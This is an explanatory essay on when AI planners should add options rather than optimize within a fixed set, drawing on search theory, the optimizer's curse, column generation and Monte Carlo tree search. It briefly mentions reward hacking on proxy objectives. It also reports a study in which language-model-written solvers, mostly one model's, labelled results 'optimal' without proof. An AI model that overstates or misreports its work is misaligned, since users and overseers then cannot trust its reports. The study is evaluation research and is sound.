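# When AI planners should widen the action space rather than optimize within it

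## What it means to widen an action space, and what a new option is worth

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that compares possible courses of action and picks one. Most planning theory is about how to compare them. But a planner can pick only from the actions it compares, so it may choose correctly every time and still do worse than it could have. The philosopher John Pollock gives an example in *Against Optimality*. An autonomous agent with a one-ton truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. It compares three actions: carry the gold in one trip, carry the silver in one trip, or load both together. Loading both has the highest expected value, even allowing for the risk to the truck's springs, so the agent loads both. If there is time for two trips, it would have done better to take the gold first and go back for the silver, but that plan was not among the three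 actions it compared.

A planner's action space is the set of actions or plans it can choose from. An option is any one of these, unlike in reinforcement learning, where the term means a skill that runs over several steps. Widening the action space means adding options to the set under consideration. The planner ranks options by an objective, the quantity it has to maximize or minimize. For the truck, this is the value of the metal delivered, minus the cost of the trips and of any broken springs. Often nobody can measure what they want directly, so designers use a proxy objective, a measurable substitute such as tons moved per day. The proxy can diverge from the real goal, as when a truck moves many tons in the week before its springs break. The evaluator is whatever scores or vets an option, whether a formula, a test, a model or a person.

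Pollock argued that outside small, closed problems, no list of possible plans is complete, because a plan can always be extended. Suppose an office robot must deliver a document to one of two offices, and the first is easier to reach. Delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery beats only delivering to the first. Delivering to the first and then recharging beats that, and so on for as long as there are useful errands to add. Pollock concluded that "optimal" has a meaning only relative to a set of alternatives, and that an agent should instead judge a new plan by how it changes the value of everything the agent has already undertaken, its "master plan". He allowed that a mail-delivery robot could probably manage with a fixed list. In less closed settings, somebody has to decide how far to look for more options.

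### Three kinds of widening

The mildest kind of widening is to search further in a space that the designers have already defined. *Marginal Utility for Planning in Continuous or Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Ahmad, Lelis and Bowling, 2020) studies this in simulated curling, where players slide stones across ice towards a target. Shots vary in speed and angle, so there are infinitely many, and the planner tests only a short list proposed by a separate program, the generator. The usual generator learns to propose good shots, but its proposals bunch together in one region of the space, so the planner never finds a better shot elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues instead trained a generator by crediting each new candidate only for the amount by which it beat the best one before it. Over 3,072 test positions, this gained more than 0.15 points per final shot, which could add up to a full point over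 a standard ten-round game. In other settings too, thirty near-copies of a good option add very little to the first.

A planner can also gain options when people permit something not yet known to be safe. Suppose a shorter road crosses a bridge that nobody has load-tested. The truck's planner can represent the route and calculate its fuel use precisely, but a rule excludes the route. The missing evidence is about whether crossing would cause harm, and the obvious way to get it is to drive across.

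Widening requires invention when the planner cannot represent the option at all. A program whose only actions are "load", "drive" and "unload" cannot plan to hitch a trailer. A person or another program must first add the trailer to its vocabulary, and the evaluator must then score an option its designers did not anticipate.

Whether a planner finds an option or invents it depends on how it represents actions. A program that can chain actions together can easily find the option of making two trips, but a program that can represent only single trips would have to invent it.

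An AI that finds a new option can act on it or offer it to a person, who decides. If the AI acts, its own evaluator is the only check. A person can catch that evaluator's mistakes, provided they have time to look and judge by something other than the AI's own numbers. A dispatcher needs perhaps a minute to see that the two-trip plan is better, but a dispatcher given four hundred plans will read only the top few, so the AI's ranking will largely determine the choice. Acting directly also makes the AI harder to predict, because people can no longer read its possible behaviour off a list, and an unlisted option may increase the AI's power, meaning its average ability to achieve many different goals.

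### When another option is worth looking for

Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) works out how long a searcher should keep looking. The searcher faces closed boxes, each holding an unknown reward drawn from a known distribution, and pays a fee to open each one. They open boxes one at a time, stop whenever they like, and keep only the best reward found. Weitzman proved that the best policy needs only one number per box, its reservation price, which is the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between keeping it and paying to open the box. Under this policy, the searcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation price and stops when the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

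If all the boxes are alike and rewards arrive at once, the rule becomes very simple. Let y be the best option so far, X the unknown value of the next one, and c the cost of finding and checking it. Look again as long as

E[max(X − y, 0)] > c.

The left side is the expected improvement. It counts only the cases where the new option is better than what the searcher already had, because otherwise the searcher keeps the old option.

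Suppose option values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected improvement from one more look is about 0.40 when the best option so far is worth 0, 0.083 when it is worth 1, and 0.0085 when it is worth 2. If each look subtracts 0.1 from the final value, the searcher should keep looking until they find an option worth at least about 0.90, which takes five or six looks on average. If each look subtracts 0.01, the threshold rises to about 1.94, which takes about 38 looks on average.

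That is the basic case for letting machines widen the list, since a machine can make c small. But c includes checking each option. If a program drafts designs almost instantly but an engineer needs a day to vet each one, c is barely smaller than before, and the rule gives no reason to look at many more designs.

The best option to try first can be one that is worth less on its own. Weitzman imagined a firm choosing between two research projects. Project alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Project omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At 10% interest, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the firm should try omega first, because the expected value is 56.3 if it starts with omega and 55.9 if it starts with alpha. If omega succeeds the firm can stop, and if it fails alpha is still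 available. Omega also has the higher reservation price, roughly 58 against 56. How far a project's payoffs might fall below its reservation price doesn't affect that price, so a strange proposal with a small chance of being excellent can be worth investigating before a solid one.

This holds only if looking does no damage. Weitzman mentioned in a footnote that the same equations can cover a search that might end in a "catastrophic accident", wiping out all rewards. Suppose a searcher already holds an option worth 2, and each further look carries a 1% chance of losing it. Another look has an expected loss of 0.02 and an expected gain of less than 0.0085, so it is a mistake even if it is free. If the option were worth only 1, the same risk would be worth taking. For the untested bridge, then, how much the truck's owner could lose matters as much as how good the road might be.

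Weitzman also assumed that nobody takes a box without opening it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, dropped that assumption and found that both the order of search and the stopping point can change. A searcher who skips the inspection saves its cost but risks taking a box worth less than expected. An AI makes the same trade, often on someone else's behalf, when it acts on a new plan without testing it.

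Weitzman's model also assumes that all the boxes are available from the start, and he listed "randomly generated new opportunities" among the things it left out. *Sequential Learning with Endogenous Consideration Sets* (Pavan and Fershtman, 2020) lets the searcher choose at each step between examining an option already on the list and looking for more. An online shopper makes this choice when deciding whether to click on a product or on "next page". Under the paper's conditions, expanding the list has its own reservation price, and the searcher does whatever has the highest price at each step. If the prospects of finding new options stay constant or improve, the searcher never returns to the options they passed over when they expanded the list. If the prospects get worse with time, the searcher may return to them.

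A common way to improve a language model's answers is to have it write N of them, score each with a second model (the reward model) and return the one with the highest score. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) instead applies Weitzman's rule, treating each answer as a box. The distribution of scores isn't known in advance, so the program estimates its upper end from the answers so far and stops once the best score exceeds an optimistic estimate of the reservation price. Over 200 prompts, four language models and two reward models, it typically matched the scores of the fixed-N method with 15–35% fewer answers. Both methods take the reward model's score as the value of the answer, just as Weitzman assumes a searcher learns exactly what is in a box on opening it, but most evaluators are less reliable than that.

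### The optimizer's curse

When estimates contain errors, the option with the highest estimate tends to be one that was overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their main figures and gives a short proof. The proof assumes that every estimate is right on average. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher than that option's. So the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. Since the best option's error averages zero, the winner's averages zero or more, and in practice more.

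*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the overestimate as the size of the errors times a factor that grows with the number of options. The second column below shows that factor for equally good options with independent normal errors. The last two columns cover a more hopeful case, in which true values and errors vary equally, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Options compared | Overestimate, all options equally good | Winner's estimate, options differ | Winner's true value, options differ |
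|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

When the options are equally good, none of the apparent gain from a longer list is real. When they differ, going from 10 options to 100 raises the winner's true value by about 0.7 but its estimated value by about 1.4, so anyone who budgets on the estimate will be more disappointed than with the shorter list. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is over-optimism about the chosen option, which may still be the best available.

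Big differences between options weaken the effect, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts the overestimate at 0.54 when the spacing equals one standard deviation of error, up from 0.22 in the original paper. The overestimate nearly vanishes only at a spacing of three standard deviations, where it is 0.07. Shared errors also weaken the effect. If every plan for an oil field relies on the same estimate of how much oil is there, an error in that estimate raises or lowers the value of all the plans together and doesn't favor any one of them.

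Something similar happens in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated most. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled \$900 million and the second-highest bids \$370 million, according to a review that *Decision System Engineering* cites. The number of rivals also mattered. In the same review, bidders in groups of three or four made a profit, though a smaller one than theory predicted, and those in groups of six or seven lost money.

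The curse also distorts the stopping rule. Suppose the searcher's best option so far is average. Another look would be worth 0.40 with perfect checking, but only 0.28 if errors are as large as the real differences between options, because the searcher will sometimes switch to an option that only looks better. A planner that takes the noisy scores at face value will compute 0.56, so it will search too long and overestimate what it gained.

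Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested how large this effect can be in practice. Several countries use software to assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, and published studies estimate that this raises employment by 22–75%. Bastani and colleagues built a simulation that closely resembled one of these studies, except that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method fits a model to past data, uses it to choose assignments, and then uses a model again to predict their results. In the simulation, this method estimated gains of around 60%. This doesn't prove the published gains false, but the method could have produced figures of that size with no gain at all. Measuring gains with a model is common. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from decisions optimized on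 a fitted model, 53 also used a model to measure the gain, and 35 of those used the same model.

Fitting a second model to separate data did not solve the problem. Models of the same type can make the same mistakes, and the optimizer favors decisions whose value both models overestimate. The same thing could happen when one AI checks another's proposals. The alternative, which Bastani and colleagues call the gold standard, uses only real outcomes from past cases in which someone happened to make the decision that the new policy recommends. Such cases become scarce as the action space grows, and there are none for a newly invented option.

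### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as a piece of evidence, to weigh against what one knew already. The planner starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values of options of this kind. It adds a description of how large the errors in its estimates tend to be. Bayes' rule then combines the two into a revised value for each option, and the planner ranks options by that. If the prior and the errors are normal, the revision pulls each estimate towards the prior average by a fixed proportion. The part of the distance that survives is

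τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ that of the errors. In the table's last two columns both are 1, so half survives, and the winner's revised estimate matches its true value on average. Picking the highest revised value adds no new bias, because the revision has already used all the estimates, including the fact that one of them came out on top.

When every option is equally uncertain, shrinking the estimates changes the forecast but not the ranking. It changes the ranking when some options are much less certain than others, as is normal when new options join old ones. In the comments under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay by the blogger lukeprog, a reader described ten labeled boxes of gold coins. One box was labeled 50, and its label was exact. The labels on the other nine could be off by up to 19 coins, and the highest of them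 read 60. Each of those nine boxes held 45 coins. A planner that trusts the labels takes the box labeled 60 and gets five fewer coins than the exact box holds. A planner that shrinks the uncertain estimates far enough takes the box labeled 50.

How far to shrink the estimates depends on τ and σ, and getting these wrong can mislead the planner badly. Suppose the errors are really twice as large as the planner assumes. It then keeps half of each estimate when it should keep a fifth, and with ten options it expects about 1.7 from a winner whose true value averages 0.7. Ben-Haim objects to the remedy by asking "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability distributions. One answer is to take them from a record of similar choices. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does this for online experiments, with a model that learns from many experiments together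 but can still shrink each by a different amount. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that a decision-maker who wants an honest forecast of the winner's value may need a different method from one who wants to keep regret low.

Ben-Haim prefers not to use a prior. His planner sets a minimum acceptable result, then picks the option that would still meet that minimum under the largest error in its estimate, measured relative to the estimate's typical error. This tends to favour familiar options, and the planner still needs some idea of how large the errors are.

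Neither method corrects for consistent bias in the evaluator, as happens when the objective is a poor proxy and a wider search finds ways to score well that the designers never wanted (reward hacking). An option unlike anything before it also has no record from which to set a prior. The remaining remedy is to try the winner again, on a small scale if possible, and measure the real outcome. A new measurement with independent errors is free of the selection bias that made the option look good. The time and money it takes should be counted in c, the cost of looking, before the search begins.

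## Cutting stock: a solver that adds an option only when it is sure to pay

For some industrial problems, a program can calculate what a new option would save before anyone tries it. The standard example is the cutting-stock problem. A supplier keeps metal rods or paper rolls in standard lengths, customers order shorter pieces, and the supplier wants to fill the orders from as few rods or rolls as possible. An option is a cutting pattern, meaning one way to cut up a rod or roll, and a plan specifies how many to cut with each pattern.

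If customers order 40 different lengths, there are about 1.1 million possible patterns for a rod with room for any five pieces, and about 314 million for a rod with room for any eight. Gilmore and Gomory (1961), in *A Linear Programming Approach to the Cutting-Stock Problem*, showed how to plan without listing them. Instead of looking through existing patterns for a good one, they wrote, "we simply create a useful column by solving an auxiliary problem". A column is a pattern written as a list of numbers, and the method is now called column generation.

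Others had the idea before them. *Column Generation for Linear and Integer Programming* (Nemhauser, 2012) traces it to 1958 work on network flows by Ford and Fulkerson, who had tried their method only by hand on a few small cases. *Optimizing with Column Generation* (Uchoa, Pessoa and Moreno, 2024) points to a 1951 Russian book on cutting stock by Kantorovich and Zalgaller, which contained a complete algorithm of this kind.

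### Pricing a pattern before using it

*Column generation methods*, a set of lecture notes from Padua by De Giovanni, Di Summa and Zambelli, gives a small example. A company has iron rods 11 m long and must supply 48 pieces of 2.0 m, 35 of 4.5 m, 24 of 5.0 m, 10 of 5.5 m and 8 of 7.5 m. Only 25 cutting patterns exist, few enough to check by hand.

The solver first relaxes the problem by allowing fractions of a rod, such as 17.5 rods cut the same way, because that makes the best plan much easier to find. It starts with one pattern per length. A rod gives five 2.0 m pieces, or two of 4.5 m, 5.0 m or 5.5 m, or one of 7.5 m. With only these patterns, the order takes 9.6 + 17.5 + 12 + 5 + 8 = 52.1 rods.

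Solving the relaxed problem also gives each length a dual price, which is how much the total number of rods would rise if customers ordered one more piece of that length. A 2.0 m piece has a dual price of 0.2 rods, because five come from each rod. The three middle lengths each have a dual price of 0.5. A 7.5 m piece has a dual price of 1, because under the current patterns the remaining 3.5 m of its rod is wasted.

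One pattern not yet in the plan cuts a rod into one 7.5 m piece and one 2.0 m piece, whose current prices total 1.2 rods. The pattern's reduced cost is the one rod it uses minus the total price of its pieces, or 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Because the reduced cost is negative, the plan saves 0.2 rods each time it uses the pattern. It can use the pattern for eight rods, which saves 1.6 rods and brings the total down to 50.5.

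The solver doesn't need a list to find this pattern. It looks for the whole numbers of pieces, z₁ to z₅, that make the total price

0.2z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.5z₃ + 0.5z₄ + z₅

as large as possible while the pieces still fit on the rod:

2.0z₁ + 4.5z₂ + 5.0z₃ + 5.5z₄ + 7.5z₅ ≤ 11.

This is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited space. Gilmore and Gomory solved it by dynamic programming. They found the most valuable way to cut every length of rod using one kind of piece, then used those answers to find the best way with two kinds, and so on.

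If the best pattern's total price exceeds 1, the cost of a rod, the solver adds that pattern, recalculates the plan and the prices, and searches again. The run takes four rounds.

| Round | Rods needed (relaxed) | Prices of 2.0, 4.5, 5.0, 5.5 and 7.5 m pieces | Most valuable pattern | Its total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | one 7.5 m, one 2.0 m | 1.2 |
| 2 | 50.5 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | two 4.5 m, one 2.0 m | 1.2 |
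| 3 | 47.0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | one 5.0 m, three 2.0 m | 1.1 |
| 4 | 46.25 | 0.167, 0.417, 0.5, 0.5, 0.833 | several tie | 1.0 |

The value of a 7.5 m piece falls in round 2 because its offcut now supplies a 2.0 m piece. In round 4, no pattern is worth more than the rod it uses, so the solver stops after building three new patterns.

A pattern with a negative reduced cost is sure to improve the plan unless several sets of prices fit that plan equally well, in which case it may save nothing. Adding it still does no harm, and the solver carries on.

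The relaxed plan uses the three new patterns for 8, 17.5 and 7.5 rods, cuts 8.25 rods into pairs of 5.0 m pieces, and cuts 5 into pairs of 5.5 m pieces. The company needs whole rods, so it rounds each number up, which gives 48 rods. This plan makes 26 pieces of 5.0 m, but the customers want only 24, so the company can leave out one rod and use 47. No plan can use fewer, because the order takes at least 46.25 rods even when fractions are allowed.

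The gap between the relaxed and whole-rod answers is usually this small. According to Nemhauser, it was always less than one rod in a very large number of randomly generated problems, although mathematicians have constructed cases where it exceeds one. When the gap leaves it unclear whether a whole-number plan is the best one, a solver can use branch-and-price, which keeps generating patterns while it searches over whole-number plans.

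### Why the stopping test is a proof

At the final prices, the pieces in the order are worth 46.25 rods, and no pattern yields pieces worth more than one rod. So any plan that fills the order must use at least 46.25 rods, even if it uses patterns the solver never examined. The current plan uses exactly that many. A single search for the most valuable pattern is therefore enough to show that no missing pattern can improve the plan, whether 17 are missing or 314 million.

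This solver stops when no better option is left, whereas Weitzman's searcher may stop while a better one is still in a closed box. The optimizer's curse does not apply, because the solver calculates the saving from the lengths and the order rather than estimating it.

The same reasoning shows how much a solver could lose by stopping early. In round 1 the order is worth 52.1 rods and the best pattern is worth 1.2, so every plan needs at least 52.1 / 1.2 ≈ 43.4 rods. Further search could therefore save at most 8.7 rods. *When Simpler Beats Learned* (Antonov, Šůcha and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound of this type when its solver runs out of time.

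All this depends on an exact search, a complete description of what counts as a pattern, and a known objective.

Gilmore and Gomory also had a quicker search, which ranks pieces by price per metre and fits in as many of the best as it can, then the next best. On the iron rods, it finds the right pattern in rounds 1 and 2. In round 3 it combines a 7.5 m piece with a 2.0 m piece for a total value of 1.0, and misses the pattern worth 1.1. A solver that stopped there would report a relaxed optimum of 47.0, and its best whole-rod plan would need 48 rods, one more than necessary. Gilmore and Gomory used the quick search only to find patterns worth adding, and switched to dynamic programming whenever it found none. In their own worked example, the quick search failed on all three stock lengths, and dynamic programming then found a pattern worth 10⅓ that cost 10.

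Sometimes no exact search is practical. *CG4AI* (2026) uses column generation to build a group of AI models that together satisfy a set of constraints. Each new option is a model found by training. For neural networks, training finds only a local optimum, so when it fails to produce a useful model, one may still exist. Nemhauser recounts a similar problem with airline crew schedules. Through the 1980s and later, many airlines improved a schedule by taking a few flights at a time, listing every way to staff them, and solving again. The schedules could be good, but the airlines could not show that they were the best.

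A description of the possible patterns can include some that can't be cut. In the final iron-rod plan, three of the five patterns use exactly 11 m. If the saw blade removes a few millimetres with each cut, those patterns are impossible, even though the calculation is correct for the description the solver was given. A description can also leave out good options. Suppose the company could buy 12 m rods. A 12 m rod holds one 7.5 m piece and one 4.5 m piece, which together are worth 1.25 ordinary rods at the final prices, so it would be worth buying for less than 1.25 times the ordinary price. The solver can easily calculate this once someone adds 12 m rods to the description, but it will never add them itself.

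In other cases nobody can write the description in advance. *Integrating Learning and Optimization for Open Transport Capacity Pooling under Disruption* (2026) considers a planner that has a list of outside transport providers but doesn't know what each can offer, or on what terms, until it has requested a quotation and verified the reply. Only then can it calculate a reduced cost. A learned model can suggest whom to ask first, but the provider it ranks highest may be ineligible, in which case the request produces no option.

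If the objective is incomplete, the plan that the solver proves optimal may not be the best one. Paper mills, for example, also have to pay for set-ups, loading and shipping, and *End-to-End Supply Chain Planning in the Paper Industry* (2026) notes that the usual cutting models leave out loading and shipping.

### Letting learned models propose the options

Since the exact search is often slow, researchers have tried using machine-learned models to propose columns. This is fairly safe because each proposed column must still have a negative reduced cost to be added, and the solver still stops only when an exact search finds no more such columns. A bad model can therefore waste time, but it can't make the final answer wrong.

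The measured gains vary a lot. Antonov and colleagues studied graph coloring, which means coloring the points of a network with as few colors as possible so that no two linked points match. An option is a set of points that can share a color. Each point has a dual price, and a set is worth adding if its total price exceeds 1, just as with the rods. The leading learned method scores each point with a trained model and builds sets at random, favoring points with high scores. Antonov and colleagues kept the random construction but used the dual prices as scores instead of training a model.

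On 81 standard test graphs, their version took a geometric mean of 384 seconds, against 953 for the learned method. It reached a proven stop within an hour in 57% of runs, against 39% for the learned method. Even ignoring the prices and treating all points alike was faster than the learned method, at 747 seconds. One likely reason is that the trained model gave high scores to only a few points, so further samples added little variety. The learned method also did worst, relative to the simple one, on graphs unlike the random ones used to train it.

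Butkeraites (2026), in *Can a Language Model Write the Weights?*, had a language model write the weights of small neural networks without training. In one test, a network chose which road links to keep in a quick search for delivery routes. Over 34 problems, the solver took 1.02 times as long with the network as with a standard rule, effectively a tie. The exact search took most of the time in either case, so better proposals from the quick search could save little.

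In *Imperfect Is Perfect*, Liu and Yang (2026) got much larger gains by preparing options before the solver started. They trained a network to guide a program that builds a large pool of plausible delivery routes. The solver keeps this pool outside its plan, checks it each round, and adds only routes that pass the reduced-cost test. On 95 problems with 300 to 1,000 customers, this method reached a certified bound in 26% of the time a leading exact solver needed. Adding a learned starting point for the prices and running the exact search on a graphics processor cut that to 13%.

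When Liu and Yang started the solver with the set of routes that the best relaxed plan uses, it failed to finish on half of their hardest problems. Those routes give the solver the right total immediately, but its prices may still be wrong, and it can't stop until it has prices at which no missing route is worth adding. Ordinary routes that never appear in the final plan help to determine those prices. A model can also help by predicting the prices, which in *Predictive Dual Smoothing for Column Generation* (2026) reduced both the number of patterns generated and the running time on cutting-stock problems.

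The pool doesn't always need a learned model either. Liu and Yang also tested the idea on 25 problems of assigning jobs to machines. The original solver took 57 seconds on average, and a version in which a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) proposed the schedules took 171. A version that filled the pool with schedules from a simple randomized rule took 5.4 seconds. All three certified 20 problems. With smoothed prices and a learned starting point as well, the solver certified all 25.

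Language models can now write the whole solver. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 81 problems, 36 of them for column generation. Each solver had to run within a minute, return a valid plan within 1% of the best possible cost, and use the required method. Another language model read the code to check the method. Of 972 first attempts, 853 passed, including all of those by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

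The checker rejected 108 attempts, counting retries, and 93 of these had returned plans that passed every other test. In 96 of the 108, the solver labeled its answer "optimal" without having proved it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 92 of those solvers. The checker was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the models under test. Cheng and colleagues did not review the accepted solvers by hand.

In one cutting-stock problem, Claude Sonnet 5's solver found a plan with 87 stock pieces, which was the minimum. But it labeled the plan optimal because it was the best whole-number plan using the patterns generated so far, and a missing pattern might have allowed a better one. After the model received the checker's explanation, its next solver again returned 87 pieces but labeled the result optimal only if the relaxed bound rounded up to 87. Without the explanation, the model made the same mistake in all ten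 attempts.

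## Tree search: deciding when to try a new move and when to refine an old one

A cutting-stock solver can calculate what a new pattern will save before adding it, but a program that plays a board game usually has to play a new move out, often many times, to estimate how good it is. Each of these trials leaves one fewer for examining the moves the program already has.

Monte Carlo tree search is a standard way to divide up those trials. Each node in the tree is a position, starting with the current one at the root, and each branch is a move. *GLIDE* (2026) describes a four-step loop in which the search follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds a new node, plays on from there to get a result, and uses that result to update the average of every node it passed through. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), this worked well for Go because researchers had found no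 efficient formula for judging a position and could use averages over sampled games instead.

At each position, the usual rule picks the move with the highest value of

x̄ + c√(ln n / m),

where x̄ is the move's average result, m is the number of times the search has tried it, n is the number of visits to the position, and c sets how strongly the search favors neglected moves. Suppose a position has had 100 visits and c is 1. One move has won 60% of 80 trials and scores 0.84. Another has won 50% of 20 trials and scores 0.98, so the search tries that one next.

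A move with no trials has an infinite bonus, so the search tries every move once before it repeats any. On a Go board this takes at most 361 trials. But a robot arm can turn through any angle, and a language model can write endless different answers to one question, so there is always another untried move. After 1,000 trials, the program has tried 1,000 moves once each and examined no replies to them. If it then picks the move with the best result, it is highly vulnerable to the optimizer's curse.

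### Rationing new moves

The usual remedy is progressive widening, which limits how fast the list of moves can grow. Rémi Coulom used it for Go in *Computing "Elo Ratings" of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007). His program ranked moves by patterns learned from past games and let them into the search a few at a time, best first. Couëtoux and colleagues (2011), in *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees*, applied the idea to problems with a continuous range of moves. In its common form, the search adds a move only while the number already tried is below

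C n^α,

where n again counts visits to the position. With C = 1 and α = 0.5, 100 visits allow 10 moves and 10,000 visits allow 100. The average number of trials per move therefore rises from 10 to 100, so the search can examine old moves in more depth even as it adds new ones. With α = 0, the list has a fixed length. With C = 1 and α = 1, every visit goes to a new move.

Couëtoux and colleagues also handled moves with random outcomes. If wind or friction varies continuously, the same move leads to a slightly different position every time, so the search never reaches the same position twice. They limited the number of outcomes in the same way as the number of moves. Once a move reaches its limit, the search returns to one of its earlier outcomes.

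The best growth rate depends on how rare good options are. *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Audibert and Munos, 2008) studies a gambler with an endless supply of slot machines, each with its own unknown average payout. On each pull, the gambler either tries a new machine or returns to an old one. The chance that a new machine's average payout is within ε of the best possible is roughly ε^β, so near-best machines are rarer when β is higher.

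If β is at least 1, the gambler should have tried roughly n^(β/(β+1)) machines after n pulls. If β is below 1 and the best possible average is below the maximum payout, the number is roughly n^(β/2). Without constant factors, these formulas give the following numbers of machines for 10,000 pulls.

| β | Share of machines within 0.01 of the best | Machines to try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
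| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 460 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

This is progressive widening with an exponent that depends on β, and α = 0.5 is right when β is 1. When β is 3, the best of 1,000 machines will probably still fall about 0.1 short of the best possible.

A planner rarely knows β in advance, and β can differ from one problem to the next. A program looking for one good answer also has more reason than the gambler to try new options, because it needs only its best result to be good, while the gambler loses money on every bad pull. But the program can also improve an answer by revising it, which the gambler can't do with a slot machine, and this favors refining old options.

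### Letting the scores decide

Suppose a language model has 128 attempts at a programming problem. It could write 128 independent answers, which is called repeated sampling. If each has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 72%. If each has a 0.01% chance, it is 1.3%. Alternatively, the model could write one answer and repeatedly revise it after reading the test results, which is called sequential refinement. This can repair a program that is nearly right, but if the first attempt takes the wrong approach, the model may use all its attempts on that approach.

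*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) combines trying new answers with refining old ones in AB-MCTS (adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search), a method developed at the Japanese company Sakana AI. Each node is a complete answer with a score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of tests it passes. Every node also has an extra child, GEN, so the search can choose to widen at every step. Choosing GEN generates a fresh answer at the root and another revision of an existing answer lower down.

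The usual selection formula can't score GEN because GEN has no children, so AB-MCTS uses Thompson sampling instead. For each branch, it keeps a probability distribution over the score of the next answer from that branch. It draws one random number from each distribution and follows the branch with the highest draw. This means it will sometimes follow a branch with a low average but an uncertain outcome.

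One version, AB-MCTS-A, first chooses between GEN and a single branch that covers all further work on existing answers. If scores lie between 0 and 1, it can describe each branch by a Beta distribution, whose two parameters are

0.5 + (sum of scores) and 0.5 + (sum of shortfalls from 1).

Suppose four new answers have scored 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, and two revisions have each scored 0.75. The distribution for a new answer is Beta(2, 3), with a mean of 0.4, and the distribution for another revision is Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.67. The draw for a new answer is higher 20% of the time. If the next two revisions fail every test, the distribution for revision also becomes Beta(2, 3), and the chance of trying a new answer rises to 50%. If the search chooses revision, it makes another draw for each existing answer to decide which to revise.

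The other version, AB-MCTS-M, groups each answer with all its later revisions. It models each score as the group's quality plus random variation, and each group's quality as an overall average plus a group-specific deviation. A new answer starts a group with no scores, so its predicted score depends on the overall average and how much existing groups differ. The new answer is therefore usually the most uncertain branch, which makes the search more likely to try it. The model also pulls the estimate for a group with few scores towards the overall average, much as Smith and Winkler recommend for any uncertain option.

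Progressive widening would add answers at the same rate whether the existing ones were improving or stuck. AB-MCTS adds more when revision isn't working.

### How much adaptive widening gains

Misaki and colleagues tested AB-MCTS mainly with the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They used two sets of competitive programming problems (CodeContest and LiveCodeBench), the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, and three machine-learning competitions from MLE-Bench. Most runs allowed 128 calls to the model. On the programming problems, the search scored answers using the public tests, and an answer counted as correct only if it then passed every hidden test.

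At 128 calls, AB-MCTS made only small gains on programming, and repeated sampling did best on ARC-AGI. With DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary tree search that added five answers at a time had the highest success rate on LiveCodeBench. The abstract of an early version of the paper said that AB-MCTS "consistently outperforms" repeated sampling and ordinary tree search, but the published version (Inoue, Misaki and colleagues, 2025) omits the word "consistently".

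The machine-learning competitions are better evidence for the method. With GPT-4o, sequential refinement was the best of the simpler methods at predicting the properties of transparent conductors, ordinary tree search was best at identifying authors, and repeated sampling was best at predicting which requests for free pizza would succeed. AB-MCTS-M did well on all three, although each task was run only once. Nobody could have known beforehand which simpler method would work best, so a method that is close to the best on every task is useful even if it seldom wins by much.

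AB-MCTS showed a larger gain on the 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a transformation, and the model writes a program to perform it. In Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI*, repeated sampling with OpenAI's o4-mini produced a correct program for 23% of puzzles within 250 calls, and AB-MCTS did so for 27.5%, a difference of about five puzzles. The gap became clear only after about 50 calls. A version that also chose among o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved more than 30%. On one puzzle, o4-mini wrote a wrong answer that the other two models used as a hint to find the right one. Part of this additional gain therefore came from having different sources of answers rather than from the rule for when to widen.

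AB-MCTS also tends to search widely but not very deeply. AB-MCTS-A reaches a revision of a revision only by choosing existing work over a new answer several times in a row, and the chance of this falls quickly with depth. In tests by Misaki and colleagues, AB-MCTS consistently built wider trees than ordinary tree search. Breadth seems to matter more than depth in language models' own reasoning too. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the moves that models considered during a board game. Models that searched more played better, mainly because they considered more first moves, not because they looked further ahead.

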